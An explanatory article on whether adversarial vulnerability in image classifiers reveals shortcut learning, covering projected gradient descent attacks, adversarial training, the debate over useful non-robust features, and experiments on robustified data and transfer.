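# Adversarial vulnerability as a test for unintended solution strategies

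## What the test measures and what it is supposed to show

Machine-learning models learn from labeled examples, and developers usually judge them by their accuracy on further examples of the same kind. High accuracy doesn't show which rule a model has learned. An image classifier that correctly labels photographs of cows may be responding to the animal or to the grass that cows usually stand on, and the two rules mostly agree on ordinary photographs. Researchers call a rule like the grass one a shortcut. Shortcuts tend to fail when conditions change, so researchers want to detect them beforehand. One proposed sign of a shortcut is adversarial vulnerability, which means that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to an input can flip the model's answer. If that happens, the model may have been relying on the wrong feature of the input.

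Pneumonia detection from chest X-rays is a well-documented case of a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). It reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sites, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. (The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly picked positive case above a randomly picked negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Pneumonia was diagnosed in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network trained to recognize the hospital identified it correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from either site. When the researchers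 resampled the training data so that both sites had equal rates of pneumonia, the model did about as well on the Indiana images as on new images from the training sites. When they made the rates differ tenfold, its score rose on new images from the training sites but not on those from Indiana.

Zech and colleagues found the problem by testing on images from a different hospital. It is less clear whether an attack on the network would have exposed it, and work on COVID-19 gives some reason for doubt. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as published COVID-19 detectors, and the networks lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. The researchers then swapped the small markers that show which side of the body is which, because the style of these markers differed between the positive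 and negative image collections. This changed the predicted odds of disease more than swapping random patches of the same size did, which identified the markers as a shortcut.

In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, Hirano, Koga and Takemoto (2020) attacked two versions of COVID-Net, an openly available X-ray classifier with test accuracies of 92.6% and 94.4%. They computed a single, nearly invisible pattern for each version and added it to every test image. The classifier then mislabeled between 85.7% and 87.4% of the images, usually as "COVID-19", while random patterns of the same size caused errors on at most 22.1%. These error rates show that the classifier is highly vulnerable, but they don't show whether it normally relies on side markers, the position of the shoulders or the lungs.

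### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that is chosen to make a model err but does not change what a person would judge to be the correct answer. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each color channel of each pixel, and a perturbation is a list of changes to those numbers. A norm combines these changes into a single number that measures the perturbation's size. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest individual change. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so many small changes can add up. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest size the attacker may use in the chosen norm.

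Image files usually store each channel of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every one of these numbers by up to 8. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of about 3% of the full range. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined change across all the numbers, so the attacker can concentrate it in a few or spread it over many. CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, or 3,072 numbers each. If those numbers run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to move one of them by half its range, or all of them by roughly 2.3/255.

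The norm is only a proxy for human perception. If the budget is too large, the correct answer may not stay the same after the perturbation, and an error is then no evidence against the classifier. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniform gray.

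Two numbers summarize how a model performs under attack. The attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack within a stated budget changes the model's answer to any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, to one the attacker picked. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs after an attack within that budget, and researchers contrast it with clean accuracy, which is measured on untouched inputs. Interpreting the attack success rate or robust accuracy requires knowing the norm, the budget and the attack.

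A standard way to search for a perturbation is projected gradient descent. It uses the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. The attack holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

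Here $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ denotes the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The procedure for the ℓ∞ case is as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_{x} L$, which gives, for every number in the image, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that number grew a little.
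3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every number by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region (the operation $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$): any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value returns to the nearest permitted one.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then check the model's answer.

For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8, a step size of 2 and seven steps. If a pixel's original value was 120 and the random start moved it to 123, three upward steps would take it to 125, 127 and then 129. The projection would then bring it back to 128, the highest value the budget allows.

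The search can miss perturbations that exist, so a failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient methods seldom miss a perturbation with a much higher loss. But several early defenses seemed robust only because they hid the gradient from the attacker, and better-designed attacks got around them. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust models, therefore scores its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In an earlier large comparison, AutoAttack had lowered the reported robustness of almost every defense.

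Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the examples. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, uses projected gradient descent to alter each one to fool the current model, updates the weights on the altered images with their original labels, and repeats this for each batch. The resulting model is robust if its robust accuracy is substantial. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8%, so the attack made nearly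 half of its correct answers wrong.

Later models do better, but they are less accurate on clean images than ordinary models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255. On average, clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than in ordinary models of the same or similar architecture, depending on the benchmark. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and the usual budget there is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a strong robust ImageNet model with 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy.

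An attacker who cannot inspect a model can build the perturbation on another model and hope that it works on both, which is called transfer. How well perturbations transfer depends a good deal on the pair of models. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a seven-step attack made directly against the network left 50.0% accuracy. The same attack left 64.2% when made on a separately trained copy, and 86.0%, hardly any damage, when made on an ordinarily trained version. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested transfer on ImageNet with a larger budget of 16/255 and a different attack. Perturbations made on ordinary networks cut the accuracy of other ordinary networks to 32.9% on average, while those made on adversarially trained networks cut the accuracy of other adversarially trained networks to 13.2%.

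### Shortcuts and intended solutions

The inference also concerns the rule the model has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort decision rules by the data they work on. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples drawn in the same way, which is ordinary overfitting. A shortcut works on those new examples but fails when conditions change. The intended solution, the rule the designers want the model to learn, works in both cases.

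They illustrate the criterion with a small network trained to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. On images that broke the arrangement, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify by location. People would use shape, but nothing in the training images favored shape over location, or over counting white pixels (the moons were smaller). The designers' purpose determines which of these rules is the intended one.

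A classifier's rule can use core features, which determine the correct label, or spurious features, which merely accompany it in the data. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two image classifiers that both had excellent accuracy on a standard benchmark. About a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures carried a text tag naming their source, so the horse was the core feature and the tag a spurious one. One classifier relied mainly on the tag. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The other classifier, a deep neural network, relied on the horse and rider, and its prediction barely changed when the tag was removed. In medicine, a spurious feature can have a less arbitrary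 link to the label. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a drain in an X-ray predicts the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) reports that an earlier study of one network measured an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without, even though patients who don't yet have a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis.

Geirhos and colleagues describe adversarial attacks as a test under the worst possible change of conditions for a particular model. They say, cautiously, that a successful attack indicates that "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring". Some later authors go further and define a shortcut feature as any feature that is adversarially brittle. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) lists this among the field's current definitions and finds that none is generally agreed. Under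 this definition, a successful attack on such a feature necessarily reveals a shortcut. Under the criterion of Geirhos and colleagues, whether it does is an empirical question, though people still disagree about which rules should be called unintended.

### Two rates and what follows from them

Adversarial vulnerability can indicate shortcuts only if models with shortcuts are vulnerable at a different rate from models without them. Evaluating the test therefore requires checking both whether models with shortcuts test as vulnerable and whether models without them test as robust, though the second question is easy to forget. If every model were vulnerable, an attack would succeed on every model with shortcuts but could not distinguish them from the rest.

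Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose that half of 1,000 models use a shortcut, and that attacks succeed against 99% of the models with a shortcut and 97% of those without. That makes 495 vulnerable models with a shortcut and 485 without, so a successful attack on a randomly chosen model raises the probability that it uses a shortcut from 50% to 495/980, or 50.5%. If the rates are instead 90% and 30%, there are 450 vulnerable models with a shortcut and 150 without, and the probability rises to 75%.

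In general, if $p$ is the probability of a shortcut before the test, $a$ the rate of successful attacks among models with a shortcut and $b$ the rate among models without, then

$$P(\text{shortcut} \mid \text{attack succeeds}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

The ratio $a/b$ does the work. It is 1.02 in the first case and 3 in the second. The same arithmetic covers a failed attack:

| Invented success rates (with / without a shortcut) | Probability of a shortcut after a successful attack | Probability after a failed attack |
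|---|---|---|
| 99% / 97% | 50.5% | 25% |
| 90% / 30% | 75% | 12.5% |

A failed attack in the first row looks informative but is rare, occurring in only 20 models in 1,000. In practice, the models that resist are mostly those trained to resist, so resistance is primarily a sign of the training method. Whether that method also removes shortcuts needs its own evidence. Reznik and colleagues recommend measuring robustness and agreement with human categories separately.

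For ordinary image classifiers, the first row is probably more realistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of such classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced accuracy to below 10% for nearly all models without adversarial training. When almost every model fails the test, both rates are close to 100%, whatever share of the models use shortcuts. Knowing only that a model can be attacked then gives almost no information about how it reached its answers.

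Measuring the real rates is difficult because it requires models whose rule someone already knows. Showing that a model uses no shortcuts is especially hard. The neural network that Lapuschkin and colleagues found to rely on horse and rider also recognized airplanes partly by the blank padding at the edges of the image, as closer analysis showed. Testing on new data does not always expose a shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient positioning tracked COVID-19 status in both of their datasets, so a model could use positioning as a shortcut and still keep part of its score at the new hospitals. The criterion of failure under changed conditions can therefore miss shortcuts that still work under the changes tested.

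An attack is more informative if we record how much perturbation it needs. Awad and colleagues report accuracy at several perturbation budgets for 36 adversarially trained networks. A DenseNet-121 among them drops from 63.5% on clean images to 48.0% at 1/255, 33.3% at 2/255 and 8.1% at 5/255. Measuring accuracy at several budgets can distinguish models that a pass-or-fail test would treat as the same, although their ranking may depend on the budget. A large vision transformer in the same collection was slightly more accurate than a ResNet-RS-101 at 1/255 (54.7% against 54.3%) but much less accurate at 5/255 (6.7% against 12.7%). These finer measurements help identify shortcuts only if models that use shortcuts tend to differ in robustness from models that don't.

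The alternative is to examine what a successful perturbation changed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) proposes an ensemble-based measure that separates attacks that manipulate non-robust features from attacks that don't. Non-robust features are patterns that predict the label on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse. Only attacks that manipulate these features point to something the model learned from its data, and even they don't show whether the designers would have objected to it.

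## How predictive but brittle features make a classifier attackable

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that many attacks work by reversing patterns that a model has learned from its data. It argued that photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label, on new images as well as training images. Nothing in training for accuracy alone stops a network from using these patterns, and a small perturbation can reverse them. Most earlier explanations had treated adversarial vulnerability as an aberration and blamed overfitting or the very large number of dimensions in image data. The paper is still the strongest case for treating vulnerability as evidence about what a model has learned, although later tests have weakened part of it.

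### Many weak clues and one strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already described the mechanism in a toy model. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a list of numbers from which a classifier has to recover the label. The number $x_1$ is a strong clue that equals the label 95% of the time. The remaining $d$ numbers are weak clues. Each comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 whose mean leans slightly towards the label:

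$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } 0.95\\ -y & \text{with probability } 0.05\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With 10,000 weak clues and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of any one weak clue matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging all of them cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Its sign is right 99.87% of the time, so a classifier that uses only the average does better than one that uses only the strong clue.

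Suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak clue by 0.06 against the label moves the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, so the average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. Each shift is a small fraction of the clue's random variation, but together the weak clues now have the same distribution as in an example of the opposite class. The attacker cannot reverse the sign of the strong clue, because that would take a change of more than 1.

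Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be highly accurate both on clean examples and under this attack. If a classifier errs on at most a share $\delta$ of clean examples, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most $p\delta/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the reliability of the strong clue. With $p = 0.95$ the bound is $19\delta$, so a clean accuracy of 99% allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and 96% allows at most 76%. The factor of 19 comes from examples in which the strong clue contradicts the weak ones. These make up about 5% of clean examples, where the weak clues are right, and about 95% of attacked examples, where the strong clue is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, so every clean error it avoids by following the weak clues adds 19 errors under attack. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution itself.

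Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the weak clues. Tsipras and colleagues showed that when $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$, a standard linear classifier trained for ordinary accuracy scores above 99% on clean examples and below 1% under attack. Training on the worst-case loss instead gives a classifier that relies on the strong clue and has an accuracy of $p$ in both settings. They saw a similar pattern with linear classifiers on the MNIST handwritten digits, where the ordinary classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive features and the robust one ignored them. Ordinary training on only the more predictive features also produced a fairly robust classifier, and adding weaker features made it more accurate but less robust.

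Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in every dataset. Ilyas and colleagues describe another distribution where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still finds one that is accurate but brittle.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues turned the contrast between strong and weak clues into general definitions, which they state for two classes. A feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an input, for example a score for how furry an image looks. They rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label by at least that much:

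$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\ge\rho$$

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation is still at least $\gamma$ after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to $x$, such as those within a perturbation budget. A *useful, non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any $\gamma\ge 0$. Such a feature helps classify ordinary data, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

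Applied to the toy model with a budget of 0.06, the definitions give these values:

| Feature | Sign correct (clean / attacked) | Correlation with the label (clean / attacked) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong clue | 95% / 95% | 0.90 / 0.84 |
| One weak clue | 51.2% / 48.8% | 0.03 / −0.03 |
| Average of 10,000 weak clues | 99.87% / 0.13% | 0.95 / −0.95 |

The average is the most useful of the three features, but the attacker also damages it the most. Whether it counts as robust depends on how far the attacker can move each number. If the limit were only 0.02, the average would keep a correlation of about 0.32 and qualify as robust.

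For features that are weighted sums of the input, the attacker's effect has a simple formula, which Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derives. If $a$ is the list of weights, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The denominator $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. For an ℓ∞ budget, the numerator $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the toy model this sum is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.032, so a budget of 0.06 subtracts about 1.9 from a correlation of 0.95. Features that sum many small contributions are especially vulnerable, because the attacker can push them all in the same direction while natural noise mostly cancels.

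Goh looked for such features in the CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. He split the images into standard components, from coarse to fine, and found that the fine ones were less useful and less robust. No single component was both useful and brittle, but the sum of all the components below a certain level of robustness was, much like the average of the weak clues.

Training for ordinary accuracy rewards useful features whether or not they are robust. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. Adversarial training penalizes features that an attacker can reverse, because relying on them raises the worst-case loss.

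### Learning from perturbations alone

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain enough of these features to matter. They trained networks on images in which only the perturbations were useful for learning the correct labels. To make these images, they took an ordinarily trained network and altered every training image to make the network assign it to a chosen target class. On CIFAR-10 they used 100 steps of projected gradient descent and limited each perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, which left the images nearly indistinguishable from the originals. They labeled each altered image with its target class and trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. To a person, the entire training set looks mislabeled. They then tested the new network on unaltered images with their correct labels.

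The training set had two versions. In the random-target version, each image gets a random target class as its label, so its visible content is unrelated to the label. In the fixed-target version, all images of a class get the next class on the list, so that every dog, for example, is labelled "frog". The visible content then predicts the training label very well, but a network that learned from it would call dogs frogs in the test and lose accuracy. The fixed-target version is harder because the network has to rely on the perturbation even though the visible content also fits the training labels.

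Ilyas and colleagues ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and on a restricted version of ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network trained only on apparently mislabeled images can thus recognize ordinary ones far better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this result shows that the perturbations contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, such as a large weight on a feature that predicts nothing in new images, the second network would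 have learned to rely on that feature too and would have failed on the test images.

Several checks support this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the fixed-target perturbations with an adversarially trained network, a new network trained on the resulting images had a test accuracy of only 5.8% and gave the shifted label (calling a dog a frog) on 65.5% of the test images. It had learned from the visible content, as one would expect if the perturbations offered nothing more useful. With perturbations from the ordinary network, the new network gave the shifted label on only 16.2% of the images and the correct one on 43.7%. Networks trained with these ordinary perturbations also reached 55% accuracy (random targets) and 44% (fixed targets) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and found 62.0%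 accuracy for random targets and 33.4% for fixed targets, which is lower for the harder test but still well above chance.

There is also some theoretical support. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* proves that, for very wide two-layer networks and any data distribution, perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a network trained on them to generalize. The features don't seem limited to everyday photographs either, since *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical data. But these features are useful on average over many images, and they can still mislead on some of them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary models there.

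### Could something else explain the result?

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) pointed to a possible flaw in the random-target data. A small perturbation can shift a robust feature slightly, even though it can't reverse it. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature starts out unrelated to them. The attack then raises it slightly in every image labeled "cat" and lowers it slightly in every image labeled "dog", which creates a faint correlation. A new network could learn from this correlation to recognize cats and dogs by a robust feature.

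To measure this leakage, Goh trained a linear model to be robust on CIFAR-10 and took its ten features, whose robustness he could verify by calculation. He then trained a linear classifier, restricted to these features, on the random-target data. It scored 23.5% on the ordinary test images, so robust features alone can account for a good part of the 63.3% in the original experiment. Goh compares his figure with 88%, but that is the result for restricted ImageNet. The true leakage may be larger, because robust features from a deep network could carry more information than ten linear ones. Ilyas and colleagues obtained 25.2% with random-target perturbations from a robust network, which is also consistent with some leakage.

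On the fixed-target data, Goh's classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance. In these data, a cat has the feature value 1 and a label other than "cat". Even after a nudge of 0.1, the feature still points to the wrong answer on test images. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the random-target data contain leakage and say they designed the fixed-target version partly to rule it out. Goh agrees that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the accuracy in that version. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

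Goh also found a gap in the definition of a non-robust feature. Combining a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition, because the useful part predicts the label and an attacker can outweigh it by manipulating the useless part. An attack on such a mixture would reveal little about the patterns that help the model. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows such mixtures but argue that the fixed-target result rules them out as the full explanation. If they were, the attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on such data would fail the test.

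Eric Wallace, another commentator, suggested that the second network was in effect copying the first through the labels, a process known as distillation. In his experiments, networks learned from data that another model had mislabeled, without any adversarial perturbation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the second network cannot be copying the weights, since the result holds even when the two networks have different architectures. It could be copying the features, but this is what they had hypothesized, and copied features help classify new images only if they are predictive on those images. Their example is a mediocre model that labels green images as frogs. A network trained on those labels learns to associate green with frogs, and it classifies some test images correctly because many frogs do appear against green backgrounds. People can see color, though, so learning from wrong labels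 does not by itself show that a pattern is brittle. In the fixed-target experiment, the evidence for brittleness is the small size of the perturbations.

### Why perturbations transfer

If the patterns belong to the data, networks trained separately should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern in one network should often work on another. The toy model has this property, since every accurate classifier has to use the weak clues and the same shift fools them all. To test the prediction on CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on fixed-target data made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. They then measured how often perturbations made for the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The perturbations more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the fixed-target data, as judged by accuracy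 on normal test images.

The trend comes from only five architectures, and it doesn't prove by itself that shared features cause transfer. When Preetum Nakkiran built perturbations that don't transfer, new networks could not learn a good classifier from them. Engstrom and colleagues report that this result fits the same trend, which gives the explanation some support.

Transfer also depends on what the networks learn to do. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that perturbations transferred well between different architectures trained to predict labels, but poorly between those networks and ones trained on unlabeled images, for instance to fill in hidden parts of a picture, even when the architecture was the same. So the shared features seem to depend on the training objective as well as the images.

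### The data's geometry and the attacker's norm

Ilyas and colleagues also explain brittleness as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's ℓ2 norm measures a change the same way in every direction. A classifier fitted to the data should instead measure a change relative to how much the data normally vary in that direction, because a small change is informative where the data hardly vary.

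In an invented example, a classifier separates two classes using two measurements. The wide measurement has class means of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The narrow one has means of +0.1 and −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Used alone, the narrow measurement classifies 97.7% of examples correctly and the wide one 84.1%. The most accurate way to combine them gives the narrow measurement 40 times the weight of the wide one, so a typical positive example scores $1\times1 + 40\times0.1 = 5$. An attacker can reduce this score to zero, the decision boundary, by changing the narrow measurement by 0.125. If the classifier used only the wide measurement, the attacker would need a change of 1.

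Ilyas and colleagues proved a general version for two classes that follow normal distributions with the same spread. Their theorem gives the extra loss that an attacker can cause in the best-fitting ordinary classifier. For a fixed total amount of variation, this loss is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions, so that the data's own measure of distance agrees with the attacker's. In this sense, vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the two measures. The mismatch doesn't account for all of the extra loss, however, since some remains even when the measures agree. The theorem also assumes a penalty for large perturbations instead of a strict limit on their size.

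In the same setting, adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the data varied more evenly than they do. The classifier then gives less weight to measurements with little spread, even though they are reliable on clean data, and its gradient can align more closely with the line between the two class means. In the theorem, brittleness depends on the chosen norm, so a feature that is brittle under one norm may be robust under another.

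### Does removing the brittle features remove the vulnerability?

If brittle features cause vulnerability, ordinary training on data without them should produce a robust model. Ilyas and colleagues tried to create such data by "robustifying" CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network, on the assumption that it relies on robust features, and used the activations in its second-to-last layer as a list of those features. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and altered it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$:

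$$\min_{x_r}\ \big\|g(x_r)-g(x)\big\|_2$$

Here $g$ gives the activations and $x_r$ is the altered image, which is given the label of $x$. The random start is meant to break the link between the label and any features that the robust network ignores. As a control, they repeated the procedure using activations from an ordinary network. If the procedure itself made models robust, models trained on the control data should have been robust too.

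| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The network trained on the robustified images was substantially robust at the smaller budget, though much less so than an adversarially trained network. When Ilyas and colleagues ran the attack for up to 2,500 steps and also tried a different loss, accuracy at that budget fell by at most two percentage points.

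Stronger tests found much less robustness. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, trained four architectures on robustified images that they had made with the same method. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a small convolutional network kept 52.9% accuracy under projected gradient descent but 0.0% under AutoAttack, and none of the four architectures kept more than 0.4% under AutoAttack. The networks had become so confident that their gradients almost vanished around correctly classified images, so projected gradient descent had little gradient to follow. Networks trained on the robustified images that Ilyas and colleagues had released kept between 7% and 26% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of about 0.25.

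The details of training affect how much robustness remains. Li and colleagues measured about 19% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%. They note that Tsilivis and colleagues trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly altering training images, and that the choice of augmentation makes a large difference.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with a 100-step gradient attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the network trained on robustified images kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. At 3/255, they kept 42.2% and 83.2%, while an ordinary network kept 3.7%. On CIFAR-10, the 8/255 budget allows perturbations with an ℓ2 size of up to about 1.7, more than three times the largest budget in the original test. The 42.2% figure may be too high if vanishing gradients weakened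 the attack.

Li and colleagues explain the gap by concluding that the data are only one source of vulnerability and that the model must contribute another. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues instead that brittle features return during training. Its ensemble measure indicates that most successful attacks on the network at 8/255 changed predictive features, which would not happen if the remaining weakness consisted of model-specific faults. In the same paper, repeating the robustifying procedure with the activations of the network trained on robustified images produced images that resembled those made with an ordinary network. The paper suggests that the procedure controls how an image looks to the original robust network but not how a new network will process it, and that robust features may themselves consist of many brittle ones.

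The failure of the robustified data undermines the claim that cleaning a dataset is enough to make models robust. It does not affect the fixed-target experiment, which needs no list of robust features and tests only whether perturbations contain patterns that help classify real images. They do, so at least some adversarial vulnerability comes from real predictive patterns. The experiment doesn't show that all of it does, and Engstrom and colleagues explicitly disclaim that view. They accept that overfitting and other faults can also produce adversarial examples, and that the choice of model may determine which of the available patterns a network learns. The 43.7% measures how well a new network can classify after learning from the perturbations, not the proportion of successful attacks that depend on predictive patterns.

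This account also helps explain why nearly every ordinary image classifier is vulnerable, since common datasets contain many useful patterns that a small perturbation can reverse.

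## Whether a brittle feature is an unintended one

A network that relies on predictive but brittle patterns has not necessarily learned the wrong rule. The patterns help it classify new images, so it has not merely overfitted its training data. But the star-and-moon example of Geirhos and colleagues showed that ordinary test images can't distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution. An attack shows that a pattern is easy to reverse, which doesn't mean the pattern is unintended.

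Ilyas and colleagues do not regard a model's use of non-robust features as an error. They call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon", because a non-robust feature can matter as much as a robust one when accuracy is the only standard. People introduce the preference for robust features when they specify which perturbations a model should ignore. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that explanation methods hide patterns the model uses if they push its explanations towards what people find sensible, so developers who want faithful explanations in human terms have to change the training.

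The argument explains why networks learn brittle patterns, but it doesn't make the patterns acceptable. The labels in the pneumonia study of Zech and colleagues also left room for a strategy of recognizing the hospital, and that strategy failed at the next hospital. But a pattern is not a shortcut just because people can't see it. Geirhos and colleagues note that in medicine, designers may want a model to do better than people, and such a model might have to use information that people miss.

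### Real patterns and artifacts

Discussions of brittle features often treat every pattern as either signal or noise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) adds a third category from signal processing, the artifact. Unlike noise, artifacts can be predictive, but they come partly from how a system processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph indicates where the light source is, but its shape depends on the lens. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. When a finite sum of smooth waves approximates a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there, so whether it misleads depends on what one wants to know.

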